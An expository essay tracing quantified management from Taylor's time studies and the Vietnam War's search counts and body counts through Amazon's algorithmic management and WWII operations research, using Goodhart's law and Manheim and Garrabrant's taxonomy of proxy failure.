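# Scientific management, operations research and the McNamara fallacy as precedents for algorithmic optimization

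## What quantified management is, and the words needed to discuss it

Quantified management means using measurements to run an organization. Managers use numbers to learn what is happening, to choose between options, or to reward and punish employees. Since about 1900, factories, armed forces, car makers and city governments have adopted it in successive waves, each with its own techniques and experts. Some of these efforts worked very well and some failed badly.

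In 1964, during the Vietnam War, the South Vietnamese navy was trying to keep boats from carrying weapons to the National Liberation Front (NLF), the communist-led insurgency in the South. Its American advisers began to judge the coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched each month. According to the historian Moïse in *The War in Numbers*, the advisers pressed for more searches, and patrol vessels went where fishing boats were most concentrated because crews could search many of them quickly. The patrols paid less attention to waters where they were more likely to meet the NLF.

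The U.S. Coast Guard puts the coastline at 1,200 miles and the traffic at more than 60,000 junks and sampans. In 1963, the year before the advisers adopted their yardstick, South Vietnamese forces checked 127,000 junks, or about two checks per vessel, according to *War in the Shallows*, a U.S. Navy history of the coastal and river war. That same year, steel-hulled North Vietnamese trawlers brought an estimated 800 tons of supplies south, and the patrols detected none of them. Early in 1964 Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded U.S. forces in the Pacific, wanted to know why "all I get are messages of success" while his side was taking a beating. North Vietnam shipped 3,600 tons of weapons by sea that year. Proof of the shipments came by luck in February 1965, when an American helicopter pilot on a medical flight noticed that a small island in Vung Ro Bay was a ship covered in foliage.

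The evidence is too weak to blame the search count for all this. Moïse takes the story from the memoirs of one officer, Ho Van Ky Thoai, published in 2021. Thoai commanded the zone that included Vung Ro, so he had some reason to give more weight to the advisers' mistakes than to his own. *War in the Shallows* attributes the navy's failures to weak leadership, rotting boats and unpaid crews. In one coastal district, more than 500 of 657 men had gone six months without pay. Better-placed patrols might still have missed the trawlers. Thoai's account does support the narrower claim that the count changed where the patrols went.

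### Objective, measure, proxy and target

An *objective* is what an organization wants to bring about, whether or not anyone can measure it. The patrols' objective was to stop weapons from reaching the NLF by sea. A *measure* is a quantity that someone records regularly, such as boats searched per month.

A *proxy* is a measure that people use to stand in for an objective. In the patrol case, searches served as the proxy because they were easy to count. Nobody could count the cargoes that slipped past the patrols, because a successful smuggler leaves no record. A *target* is a value of a measure that people or machines are told to reach and are judged by. Moïse mentions no fixed quota for the patrols, but a standing demand for more searches works much the same way.

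Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, put these distinctions into symbols. Let *s* be a state of the world, which here means where each patrol goes and what it finds. The objective function *G*(*s*) gives the state's true worth to the organization, and the proxy function *M*(*s*) gives the number on the monthly form. Managers do not know *G* well enough to act on it, so they act on *M*, for instance by accepting only states in which *M* reaches some threshold *c*. The danger is a state where *M* is high and *G* is low, such as one in which a patrol boat is in the middle of a harmless fishing fleet.

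### Three uses of a number

In *Why Measure Performance?*, Behn criticizes managers who measure out of habit, because a number has no effect until somebody uses it. Behn lists eight purposes for which public managers measure: to evaluate, control, budget, motivate, promote, celebrate, learn and improve. No single measure suits all eight. Three uses are enough for the history of quantified management: to learn, to choose, and to reward or punish.

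The naval staff could have used the search records to *learn*. A chart showing the position and result of every search might have shown which waters held suspicious boats and which held only fishermen. To *choose* is to compare courses of action before committing to one, for example by asking whether money would stop more weapons if spent on coastal junks or on river checkpoints. To *reward or punish* is to score people and attach consequences to the score, as the advisers did.

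These uses require different information. Someone who wants to learn needs detail, including bad news. Someone choosing between options needs an estimate of what each would achieve, which past totals may not provide. A superior who hands out praise and blame usually wants one simple figure, which should be one the subordinate can affect by doing the job well.

The political scientist Christopher Hood makes a similar distinction in his work on British public services, which the University of Oxford's *Improving the Understanding and Use of Performance Indicators in Public Sector Management* summarizes. Hood distinguishes numbers used as intelligence, as rankings (league tables) and as targets (thresholds to meet), and he finds that the effects of one use do not carry over to all the others. His scheme covers the performance of existing services and has no separate category for comparing future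 options. That comparison was the main work of the wartime scientists and the defense analysts, so "to choose" needs its own heading here.

In practice, these uses are hard to keep separate. Behn warns that others can and will use almost any performance measure to evaluate an agency, regardless of why its managers began collecting it. The subordinates who report the figures know this, so even a manager who only wants to learn may get figures from people who expect to be judged on them.

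### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as information once it becomes a target. It comes from monetary policy. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to managing money and credit. Charles Goodhart, an adviser to the Bank of England, called the experience of operating it "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984; first published 1975). He proposed in the same paper that any regularity found in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

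In the monetary case, McIntyre (2000) explains, this happens because financial institutions can easily devise new types of assets. If the authorities restrict one kind of money, business can move into another kind, and the restricted total no longer tracks what it tracked before. Most people now quote a more general wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used it in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a study of audit in British universities, following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin.

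Strathern's wording of Goodhart's law concerns reward and punishment. Goodhart's own phrase, "control purposes", is broader. Manheim and Garrabrant show that choosing by a proxy causes some problems even when nobody is cheating or paying attention to the score.

Their simplest model is *M* = *G* + noise. Suppose a naval staff decides which stretch of coast to patrol by counting reported sightings of suspicious boats. The reports (*M*) reflect real smuggling (*G*) plus error. The stretch with the most reports probably has a lot of smuggling and probably also an upward error, since both raise the count. If smuggling and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable across stretches, then a stretch whose reports are ten above average will, on average, have smuggling only five above average. It is still the best place to patrol, but the staff will find less smuggling there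 than the reports suggested. The same effect occurs with any inexact proxy.

Choosing by a proxy can cause worse errors when it pushes an organization into conditions where the relation between proxy and objective no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant use the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limits, so its ordinary readings are a poor guide to damage in a storm. Acting on a relation can also change it. For example, a developer who picks a site by its wind speed and then crowds it with windmills will slow the wind.

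Rewarding a measure involves other people, who have purposes of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a case in which a regulator rewards a measure, and the person under the incentive finds a cause of it that the regulator had overlooked or treated as fixed. In the patrol case, that cause was the density of fishing boats. While crews patrolled wherever they expected the enemy, the number of searches gave some indication of how hard they were working. Once the advisers judged crews by that number, the crews could raise it by moving to busier water.

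Hood's research on British public services adds three habits that targets encourage. People ease off once they have met the threshold. They hold back output this year so that next year's target will be lower. They also meet the number at the expense of quality, as happened in health care with waiting times and ambulance response times. All three depend on somebody being judged, so Goodhart's law applies most strongly when figures are used to reward or punish. It applies less strongly when they are used to make choices, and least when they are used to learn, provided that the people who supply the figures trust that they won't be used against them.

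### Four ways a number can mislead

Goodhart's law describes only some of the ways a metric can fail. The Vietnam War provides examples of four separate faults, which are worth distinguishing because they need different remedies.

The number may be false, which inspection and better counting can correct. South Vietnamese commanders listed soldiers who were not serving and pocketed their pay. General William Westmoreland, the U.S. commander, estimated that these "ghosts" made up 10 percent of the nominal force, while the American adviser John Paul Vann estimated 20 percent. Numbers can also be false without fraud. For some time the U.S. command counted only men who died promptly after being hit as South Vietnamese combat deaths. When it added those who reached medical care and then died of their wounds, the total for 1966 rose from 9,469 to 11,953, Moïse reports.

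A number may be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. American officials needed to know whether the government was gaining on the insurgency, but they counted efforts, such as fortified hamlets built and goods delivered. The 127,000 checks of junks in 1963 have the same defect. Even if every check took place as recorded, Admiral Felt could have learned nothing from the total about trawlers that unloaded on dark nights. An auditor would approve such figures. The remedy, if anyone can find one, is a proxy closer to the objective.

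The number may have been sound until people were judged by it, which is the fault Goodhart's law describes. The test is whether behavior changed once the measure had consequences, and by Thoai's account it did. The fishing-boat case is mixed, though, because the 1963 record suggests that searches were a weak proxy before anyone was pressured over them. Where pressure is the cause, managers have to change how they use the number, because a more accurate count will not help much.

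Finally, the people in charge may ignore or alter a sound number. In October 1963 the State Department's intelligence bureau concluded that the war was going badly, using the kind of statistics that Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, relied on. McNamara was furious and asked the secretary of state to make sure it did not happen again. By December he was admitting that the bureau had been right about the war's direction.

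Something similar happened on a larger scale in 1967, when military and CIA analysts were estimating enemy strength at well over 400,000 but the official figure, already in the newspapers, was 297,000. The command's intelligence chief told his officers that headquarters would accept nothing higher than the published number. In October the command stopped including militias and political personnel in the total, which fell to 235,852. Better measurement does not solve this problem, since the analysts had produced better figures and their superiors did not want them. One of the purposes on Behn's list, "promote", helps to explain why: the command had to use the same numbers to inform the generals and to persuade Congress and the press.

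### From Taylor to learning systems

Around 1900 the American engineer Frederick Taylor timed factory tasks, prescribed how workers should do them and tied pay to the result. During the Second World War scientists in Britain and then the United States studied military operations and advised commanders on how to improve them, work they called operations research. McNamara spent the same war applying statistics to the management of the U.S. Army Air Forces. He went on to Ford, and from 1961 to 1968 ran the Pentagon, where his staff compared weapons by cost and effectiveness and he received body counts from the war in Vietnam. His career links several of these waves, although Moïse doubts that the military would have counted much less without him, since its briefings stayed heavily statistical long after he left. By the early 1970s New York City was using computer models to help decide which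 fire companies to close, and critics inside and outside operations research were disputing how far such methods could go in social policy. Meanwhile the statistician W. Edwards Deming was attacking numerical quotas in industry. Today part of the work these experts once did is done by learning systems, software that learns its decision rule from data or rewards instead of following rules written by an analyst.

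An institution hands optimization to software when it gives the software a measure and lets it search for the decisions that score highest, whether or not a person reviews them before they take effect. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power is applied to optimizing the proxy, and software can apply far more than a patrol crew or a planning staff. Writers on AI cite Taylor and McNamara because the two men's organizations also pursued proxies hard, and enough time has passed to check the results.

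## Scientific management: the timed task and the piece rate

Frederick Taylor joined the Midvale Steel Company in Philadelphia in 1878 as a day laborer and soon became a gang boss over its lathes. The company paid the machinists *piece rates*, a fixed price for each piece finished. Although this gave them an incentive to produce more, they had agreed among themselves on a pace for every machine, about a third of a good day's work by Taylor's estimate, and they drove out newcomers who ignored it. They reasonably expected that if they produced more, the company would cut the price, leaving them to work harder for the same wage.

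Taylor fought the agreement for about three years by dismissing workers, fining them and cutting their piece rates. Output rose, doubling on many machines. Yet he recalls in *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911) that when friends in the shop asked his advice, he told them he would resist too in their place. He decided that the main obstacle was managers' ignorance of what a proper day's work was. He admitted that the men under him together had ten times his knowledge and skill. Scientific management, also called Taylorism, began as his attempt to acquire that knowledge. Managers would study each task, time it and prescribe how to do it.

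### How time study worked

For an ordinary trade, Taylor's procedure starts with 10 or 15 men who are especially good at the job, preferably from different firms. An observer breaks each man's work into elementary motions and times each one with a stopwatch. He discards the useless and slow motions, then combines the quickest way of doing each remaining one, using the best tools he has seen, into a sequence that may differ from any the men used.

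Managers then make this sequence the standard, and instructors teach it to everyone. A planning office writes out each worker's task at least a day ahead, stating what to do, how to do it and the exact time allowed. A worker who does the task correctly within that time earns 30 to 100 percent more than the ordinary wage.

The method was strongest in metal cutting, where anyone with a lathe could check the results. A machinist at a lathe has to choose a cutting speed and a feed, which is how far the tool advances with each turn. Taylor and his colleagues studied that choice over 26 years, recording between 30,000 and 50,000 experiments in which they varied one of twelve factors and tried to hold the other eleven constant. They found, for example, that a heavy stream of water on the tool let it cut 41 percent faster. A mathematician needed two to six hours to solve the resulting formulas for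 a single job, but Taylor's colleague Carl Barth designed a slide rule that let a machinist solve them in under half a minute.

At the Bethlehem Steel Company in Pennsylvania, laborers brought their own shovels and lifted about 30 pounds of ore at a time but less than 4 pounds of rice coal, a fine, slippery grade. Taylor's experiments showed that a good shoveler moved the most in a day with about 21 pounds on the shovel, so the company began issuing different shovels for different materials. By the third year of the new system, Taylor reports, average output had risen from 16 to 59 tons a man and daily earnings from $1.15 to $1.88. The cost of handling a ton, including the planning office, fell by more than half. The company had also selected and trained its men, changed their pay and reorganized the yard, so these totals don't isolate the effect of the shovels.

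### The differential piece rate

Taylor's first pay scheme, described in *A Piece-Rate System* (1895), set two prices for the same piece. Midvale's machinists had been turning four or five steel forgings a day at 50 cents each. After timing the elements of the job, Taylor concluded that ten a day were possible. The company then paid 35 cents a forging to men who turned ten in a day and 25 cents to those who turned fewer. Taylor put the cost of running the machine at $3.37 a day, which is enough to calculate how the scheme changed both the worker's pay and the company's cost per forging.

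| Forgings in a day | Price per forging | Day's pay | Company's cost per forging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (old system) | $0.50 | $2.50 | $1.17 |
| 8 | $0.25 | $2.00 | $0.67 |
| 9 | $0.25 | $2.25 | $0.62 |
| 10 | $0.35 | $3.50 | $0.69 |

The tenth forging earned the machinist $1.25, five times as much as the ninth. A man who stopped at nine earned less than he used to earn for five. As the last column shows, the company paid less per forging when a man narrowly missed the target than when he hit it, though Taylor does not discuss this. The company still had reason to want ten, because each lathe then produced more, but an employer with few orders could have profited by setting the task slightly out of reach. The scheme therefore depended on trust, and Taylor says it took "considerable trouble" to persuade the men that the company would let them go on earning $3.50.

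According to Taylor's *Shop Management* (1903), the differential rate worked. The men turned ten forgings a day almost without fail for more than ten years, while competitors who knew what Midvale was doing never averaged much over half that per lathe. In 1893 the company dropped the higher price on this job by mistake and paid a flat 25 cents per forging. Output fell at once to between six and eight a day and stayed there for several years. Taylor considered this the best possible proof of the differential rate, but the mistake also cut the pay for ten forgings from $3.50 to $2.50, so the men may have slowed down because of the lower pay rather than the loss of the threshold.

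Later research supports the general idea that money and definite goals raise output. The psychologist Edwin Locke reviewed field studies for *The Ideas of Frederick W. Taylor* (Locke, 1982) and reported a median gain of 30 percent from individual pay incentives and an average gain of 16 percent from specific, challenging goals. Most of the pay studies concerned manual workers. But W. Edwards Deming later attacked work standards, arguing in part that they hold back people who could do more.

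### The pig-iron story

Taylor's most famous example comes from Bethlehem. By his 1911 account, the company sold 80,000 tons of iron after the Spanish-American War pushed up the price. About 75 men loaded the iron into railroad cars by hand, in 92-pound bars called pigs, and each man loaded about 12½ long tons (of 2,240 pounds each) a day. Taylor calculated that a first-class man should load 47 or 48 long tons.

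Taylor and his assistants watched the gang for several days, picked out four strong men, looked into their histories and settled on a thrifty laborer he calls Schmidt. They offered him $1.85 a day instead of $1.15. A man with a watch told him when to lift, when to walk and when to sit down, and by half past five he had loaded 47½ tons. Taylor says Schmidt practically never failed to do the same over the next three years.

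In 1974 the management scholars Charles Wrege and Amedeo Perroni compared this story with a June 1899 report by two of Taylor's assistants, James Gillespie and Hartley Wolle. Harada (1977) sets out their findings in detail in *テイラーの「銑鉄運搬作業実験」について*, a Japanese article on the pig-iron experiment. Schmidt was a real person named Henry Noll, and Taylor's starting figure was about right, since company records gave 12.8 tons a man. But there were about 10,000 tons of iron, not 80,000, and the assistants described no scientific selection.

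They described a labor dispute. The company chose ten men, nearly all Hungarians, and told them to load by the piece at 3.75 cents a ton. At that rate a man had to load almost 31 tons to earn his old daily wage of $1.15. The men refused, and the company dismissed them the next day. Two weeks later, seven men from another gang volunteered, including Noll. Five of them turned up on the first day, loaded about 32 tons each and earned $1.19, four cents more than the old wage for two and a half times the work. Only three came back on the second day. Noll, who weighed no more than 135 pounds, loaded 45¾ tons that day, and by the afternoon he was almost the only man left on piecework.

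His output also varied more than that of Taylor's Schmidt. In the first half of June 1899 he averaged 45.9 tons a day, ranging from 31 to 68. Two other men in the same records averaged more, so some workers could handle loads of this size.

Locke defends Taylor on most points. He thinks Taylor may have misremembered the tonnage, and that his published versions differ in emphasis but don't contradict one another. Wrege and Perroni had also accused Taylor of inventing the rest periods, which they took to be only the walk back from the car. Locke points out that Taylor described seated rests in addition to that walk, and that Wrege and Perroni offer nothing to contradict him. He concedes that the charge about Schmidt's selection appears to be true unless the assistants left something out, but adds that a "first-class" man in Taylor's sense had to be willing as well as strong, and Noll certainly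 was. Bad memory could explain a wrong tonnage, but it is a less convincing explanation for a detailed account of how Taylor narrowed four candidates to one.

Harada doubts that the corrections matter much in judging the system, because both versions describe a very large increase in the work expected of each man. But the corrections matter a good deal to Taylor's claim that science had determined how large the increase should be.

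### Where judgment entered the standard time

The daily task in heavy work is *Q* = *H* × *m* × (1 − *r*), where *H* is the length of the working day, *m* is the hourly rate at full speed, and *r* is the share of the day allowed for rest and unavoidable delay. A stopwatch can measure *m*, but someone has to decide whose rate to measure and how large *r* should be.

At Bethlehem, Gillespie and Wolle had ten of the best men load at top speed. The men moved 16 tons in 14 minutes and were exhausted. From this and their other observations, Gillespie and Wolle put *m* at 7.5 tons an hour. They set *r*, the share of the day allowed for rest and delay, at 40 percent, so the task for a ten-hour day was 10 × 7.5 × 0.6 = 45 tons. Harada points out that 16 tons in 14 minutes is 6.86 tons an hour for each man, which would have made the task 41 tons. If they had allowed half the day for rest and delay,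 the task would have been only 37.5 tons, even at 7.5 tons an hour. According to Harada, Taylor acknowledged in 1903 that these allowances were among the hardest things to set.

By 1911 Taylor was justifying the number with a law. Three rounds of experiments had shown no steady relation between how much mechanical work a man did and how tired he became. Barth then plotted the data and concluded that fatigue depended on time under load. A man carrying 92-pound pigs could be under load for about 42 percent of the day, and a man carrying half that weight for 58 percent. Taylor supported this by calculating that 42 percent of a ten-hour day is 252 minutes, or 0.22 minutes for each of 1,156 pigs, which is about the time it takes to walk the 36 feet to the car. This calculation shows that the men had time to walk that far, but it is not evidence that 42 percent is the most a body can stand for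 years.

The choice of worker mattered even more. Taylor reports that only one man in eight in the Bethlehem gang was physically capable of the task. He thought sympathy for the other seven was misplaced, since the company gave almost all of them other jobs. Under the same standard, a firm with no other jobs to offer would have dismissed most of the gang. Locke, though an admirer, concedes that no one ever found a final answer to the partly subjective elements of time study, such as fatigue allowances.

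### Watertown, Hoxie and the ban

General William Crozier, who ran the U.S. Army's Ordnance Department, admired Taylor's methods. Officers had already tried them in some army workshops with little resistance from the workers, according to *Den första strejken och dess följdverkningar* (2020), a Swedish essay on the strike that followed. At the Watertown Arsenal in Massachusetts, Dwight Merrick, who was neither an officer nor a foreman promoted from among the molders, did the timing. In August 1911 a foundry worker refused to work while being timed, and the molders went on strike for about a week. A House committee then investigated, and Taylor testified before it in early 1912. In his account of the strike, *Scientific Management in Action*, Hugh Aitken faults Taylor's followers for ignoring the emotional side of work.

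In 1915 the economist Robert Hoxie published *Scientific Management and Labor*, based on visits to 35 workplaces for the U.S. Commission on Industrial Relations. The book was his own, not the commission's official report. Hoxie found that practice varied widely and that no shop followed Taylor's system in full. Many employers had skipped the slow, expensive study of tools and methods and gone straight to timing jobs and setting pay. He also found that human judgment affected the standard times at many points, so he rejected the claim that time study set wages and workloads objectively.

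Taylor's defenders could reply that Hoxie had seen poor imitations of the system. Locke agrees that followers often took shortcuts and cut rates, which Taylor had explicitly warned against. This defends Taylor better than it defends his system, which was so easy to abuse that it needed some protection besides his advice. Employers could quickly see the savings from a lower rate, while good preparation cost money first.

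From 1915 to 1949, Congress attached conditions to military spending bills that barred the use of public money for stopwatch studies and bonus pay in government arsenals, but private employers remained free to use both.

### Who ends up with the knowledge

Harry Braverman, a former metalworker, made the most influential later criticism in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that Taylorism separates the planning of work from its execution. In his account, managers collect what skilled workers know, turn it into rules, and use the rules to control each step. Workers become cheaper and easier to replace because they no longer need to understand the whole job. Taylor's writing supports much of this. He wanted to substitute "a science for the individual judgment of the workman" and held that all planning must move to management.

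Braverman's account fits the time study of a craft better than it fits the metal-cutting research. No machinist had known how twelve factors combined to determine a cutting speed, so Barth's slide rule brought new knowledge into the shop as well as taking a decision away from the machinist. The sociologist Michael Burawoy, who had worked in a Chicago machine shop, raised a different objection in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979), which was that management had never captured all of the workers' knowledge in practice. The operators in his shop still had plenty of tricks for beating the piece rates, and still held back output on some jobs.

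Organized labor did not always oppose measurement. Nyland (1998) traces an interwar alliance between American unions and the Taylor Society, which Taylor's closest associates had founded. Time studies can serve workers who are able to inspect the figures and bargain over them. Control over the figures matters at least as much as the timing, and it has become an issue again now that software does the timing.

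### Algorithmic management

*Algorithmic management* is the use of software to do part of a manager's job, such as assigning tasks, setting shifts and pace, monitoring workers, or starting disciplinary action. Amazon's warehouses are the best-documented case. In 2019 *The Verge* published a letter in which the company's lawyer said that its system tracked each worker's rate and automatically generated warnings and terminations. One Baltimore warehouse had fired about 300 workers for low productivity in roughly a year. Amazon said that supervisors could override the system.

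Milder forms are now common. *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, a 2025 OECD survey of more than 6,000 firms in six countries, found that 90 percent of American firms used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79 percent in the four European countries and 40 percent in Japan. These totals include simple scheduling and time-recording programs, so they are a poor measure of how many workers have their pace set by a machine. The survey covered only managers, most of whom thought the tools improved their decisions, though nearly two-thirds had at least one worry, such as unclear accountability or harm to workers' health.

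Evidence on output is less favorable than managers' opinions. In a 2022 meta-analysis of electronic monitoring, Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples of workers and found no average effect on performance and a small increase in stress. Workers had better attitudes where the monitoring was open and less invasive. Monitoring is only part of Taylor's system, and these results do not rule out gains from better routing or scheduling.

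Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran (2025) compared injuries at Amazon warehouses with and without robots. The robotic sites had about 40 percent fewer severe injuries but 77 percent more minor ones. Robots spare workers some heavy lifting and walking, but workers' comments suggested that the remaining work was faster and more repetitive. The comparison cannot fully separate the effects of the robots from those of the quotas that came with them.

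A December 2024 report on Amazon by a U.S. Senate committee's majority staff addressed pace more directly. It described two internal studies, one that linked faster work to more injuries and another that tried to find how many items a worker could pick in a shift before back injuries became more likely. Taylor had asked a very similar question about pig iron. According to the report, Amazon declined to adopt the studies' main recommendations. Amazon rejected the report and said that later analysis had shown the first study to be wrong.

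Taylor's clerks at Bethlehem moved laborers around the yard "as chessmen are moved on a chess-board", using maps, messengers and a telephone. Each morning a laborer collected a slip describing his previous day's work, and yellow paper meant that he had missed his task and would have to improve or move to other work. A warehouse worker's scanner now serves both purposes, since it shows the worker where to go next and whether he is meeting his target.

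The scanner also records every item and every pause, whereas Taylor's observers could time only a few men for a few days. Software can set a target by comparing workers with one another, so the required pace can rise without anyone studying the job again, and workers may not know the target in advance. Taylor insisted on a large and permanent raise for anyone who met the task, but Amazon's warehouse workers earn an hourly wage, and the pressure on them comes mainly from the risk of losing their jobs.

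Several American states have responded by regulating quotas. California's law, in force since 2022, requires large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas and forbids quotas that prevent them from taking breaks or using the bathroom. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon had passed similar laws by the end of 2024. That year, California's labor commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to disclose quotas at two warehouses. The company argued that it had no fixed quotas because it judged workers against their peers. The commissioner replied that this was exactly the kind of system the law was meant to prevent, and Amazon appealed.

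The European Union has concentrated on who makes decisions about workers. Its Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as drivers and couriers. It gives them a right to an explanation of important automated decisions and requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close an account. Platforms must also assess whether their systems put undue pressure on workers. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to write it into national law. The directive does not cover ordinary warehouse employees whose employers use the same kind of software.

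## Wartime operations research: choosing the right measure, and the conditions under which it helped

Operations research, which the British call operational research, began in Britain around the start of the Second World War, when scientists helped RAF Fighter Command use its new radar stations. In March 1941 the physicist Patrick Blackett, a former naval officer, became scientific adviser to RAF Coastal Command, whose aircraft protected merchant ships and hunted German U-boats. He moved to the Admiralty, the Royal Navy's headquarters, in January 1942. That year, according to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), one of his papers inspired the U.S. Navy to set up a similar group.

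Taylor had used his figures to set a man's task and his pay. The wartime scientists used theirs mainly to learn what was happening and to help commanders choose, and gave no orders themselves. Morse and Kimball, who had both served in the U.S. Navy's operations research group, insisted in *Methods of Operations Research* (1951) that a researcher should never make the decision, because morale, politics and tradition also matter and nobody can express them in numbers. The U.S. Army Air Forces had statistical officers who kept track of planes, crews and parts, but operations researchers mostly studied what happened when forces used their equipment in combat.

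### The guns that rarely hit anything

Early in the war, enemy aircraft seriously damaged many British ships in the Mediterranean, so Britain put antiaircraft guns and crews on some merchant ships. The guns were expensive and badly needed elsewhere, and the gunners had little training. Officials argued for nearly a year over whether the guns were worth having. Analysts who examined the records found that the armed ships had shot down the attacking plane in only about 4 percent of attacks.

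That looked like a good reason to take the guns away. But Britain had armed the ships to keep them afloat, and gunfire may make a pilot miss even if it doesn't hit him. The analysts therefore compared ships that had fired with ships that had no gun or had not used it. Morse and Kimball report that in low-level attacks the bombing was considerably less accurate against ships that fired, and that the guns more than halved a ship's chance of being sunk. The figures usually quoted are about 10 percent of ships sunk when they fired and 25 percent when they did not. Dive-bombing attacks gave the same result, and the argument ended in favor of keeping the guns.

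A *measure of effectiveness* is the quantity an operations researcher uses to judge whether an operation serves its purpose. The researcher chooses this proxy by first asking what that purpose is. The count of aircraft shot down was accurate, but it was the wrong measure, so a better count would have led to the same wrong decision. Morse and Kimball thought that choosing the measure was often the most important step in an analysis, and that the person in charge sometimes had to help choose it. A statistician cannot determine, for instance, whether a city should judge its roads by the number of accidents or by the flow of traffic.

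The comparison of ships may overstate how useful the guns were, because any ship hit by bombs before its crew could reach the gun went into the group that had not fired. This could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it, since the bombers' aim also got worse.

The same kind of reasoning could count against equipment. Merchant ships in the Atlantic carried nets on long booms to catch torpedoes. The nets stopped 85 percent of one type of German torpedo and 20 percent of another. U-boats carried the two types in a ratio of about 60 to 40, so a net would stop 59 percent of the torpedoes that struck it. Nets covered three-quarters of a ship's length, which reduced the protection to 44 percent.

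This still sounds impressive. About 600 ships received nets, and U-boats later torpedoed 25 of them. Only ten of those 25 were known to have had their nets out at the time. From the damage to those ten, analysts estimated that the nets had saved the equivalent of three or four ships with their cargoes. Fitting the nets had cost about twice what those ships and cargoes were worth, not counting maintenance or the fuel and time lost because the nets slowed ships down. The analysts recommended fitting no more nets.

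People who agree on the general purpose can still disagree about the measure. In *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay*, McCue (1990) points out that the Allies could have judged their campaign by U-boats sunk, merchant ships saved or tons of cargo delivered to Britain, and that each measure favored a different way of fighting. A navy that wants to sink U-boats sends its warships to hunt them, while one that wants to save merchant ships keeps its warships beside the convoys. The British had argued over this same choice in the First World War.

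### Contacts per hour

The South Vietnamese patrols described earlier went where there were many boats to search. Allied airmen hunting U-boats nearly made a related mistake, although nobody was rewarding them for it. In one patrol area, planners saw that aircraft found far more submarines close to the shore than farther out, largely because nearly all the flying was there. The natural response was to send even more aircraft inshore, but when analysts divided the contacts in each strip of sea by the hours flown over it, the outer strips turned out to be much more productive.

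Commanders moved some aircraft outward, and the submarines there grew warier. Contacts in the outer area soon fell to four or five per thousand hours of flying, still about three times the inshore rate. Morse and Kimball add that the patrols had purposes besides finding submarines, some of which favored inshore flying.

The British used a more refined version of the same idea to track the struggle over the Bay of Biscay, which U-boats based in western France had to cross to reach the Atlantic. If aircraft fly *T* hours over an area of *A* square miles that holds *N* U-boats on average, and make *C* sightings, the *operational sweep rate* is *Q* = *CA* / *NT*, which is the area an aircraft effectively searches in an hour. Sightings alone might rise because more U-boats were crossing or because more aircraft were flying, and the formula adjusts for both.

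In the first half of 1942 the sweep rate was about 300 square miles an hour. It rose when aircraft with radar and searchlights began attacking at night. Then the Germans fitted their submarines with receivers that could detect the radar, and by late summer the rate had dropped to about a fifth of its earlier level. The British switched to a shorter radar wavelength in early 1943, and the rate recovered by midsummer. It fell again in the autumn once the Germans had new receivers. The British could see from the rate when a German countermeasure was working, so they knew when to bring in something new.

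In *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II*, the U.S. Navy's statistical history, Sternhell and Thorndike (1946) concluded that the constant exchange of measures and countermeasures was the only lesson of the campaign that stayed valid for very long. A regularity can therefore break down even when everyone on one's own side reports honestly, because an enemy has good reason to break it.

### How deep to set a depth charge

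A depth charge is a bomb that explodes underwater at a preset depth. Coastal Command's crews could not change the setting as they began an attack, so the command had to choose one for every U-boat they met. Early in the war it used 100 to 150 feet, the depth a U-boat could reach in about 50 seconds. The command reasoned that a U-boat would dive when its crew saw an aircraft coming, and that on average it would have been under water for that long when the aircraft arrived.

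Up to August 1941, only about 1 percent of attacks had definitely sunk a U-boat, and another 2.5 percent had probably done so. The physicist E. J. Williams, who worked under Blackett, studied the attack reports and found two errors in the reasoning.

One problem was aim. A U-boat moving underwater at 6 knots travelled about 500 feet in 50 seconds, in a direction the pilot could only guess. The standard 250-pound charge could destroy a U-boat only within 15 to 20 feet, so the pilot would nearly always miss even if the charge exploded at exactly the right depth.

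The other error was planning for the average U-boat. In about 40 percent of attacks, the U-boat was still visible when the charges fell or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds. The pilot knew where these boats were, but his charges exploded far below them. A typical U-boat on the surface reached down about 15 feet, so a charge exploding directly underneath at 100 feet was 85 feet from the hull, and one at 50 feet was 35 feet away. A charge exploding at 25 feet was only 10 feet away, well within the lethal radius.

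Williams judged a visible or just-submerged U-boat to be about ten times as valuable a target as one that had been down longer. If that ratio applies to each attack, the easy 40 percent of cases offered nearly seven times as much opportunity as the other 60 percent. The best depth setting was therefore the one that suited the easy targets, even if most U-boats were deeper. Morse and Kimball report a calculation that changing the setting from 50 feet to 25 would at least triple the success of an average attack. The command adopted 25 feet and told pilots not to drop their charges if a U-boat had been under for more than half a minute.

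The change took longer than popular versions suggest. According to the Air Ministry account, no available fuse could set off a charge at less than 100 feet when Williams wrote his report, and a 25-foot device did not arrive until July 1942. According to a Lancaster University history, the command had reduced the setting to 50 feet by the end of 1941, though fuse errors meant that charges probably exploded at about 65. Accounts also differ on who deserves the credit. HistoryNet credits Morse's American team, but the Air Ministry account shows that Williams had made the argument in 1941. He was not the first, since a paper from December 1939 had already pointed out that many U-boats were near the surface when attacked.

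The size of the gain is also uncertain. Morse and Kimball say that attacks became more than twice as effective within a few months, which fits the Lancaster figures of 2 or 3 percent of attacks sinking a U-boat in 1941 and 7 percent in the second half of 1942. But depth charges filled with Torpex, a more powerful explosive, became available in April 1942 and could explain a good part of the improvement. Williams's section, which had also pressed for stronger fillings, calculated that the chance of a kill rose with the cube of the lethal radius, so a 20 percent larger radius would make an attack about 75 percent more deadly.

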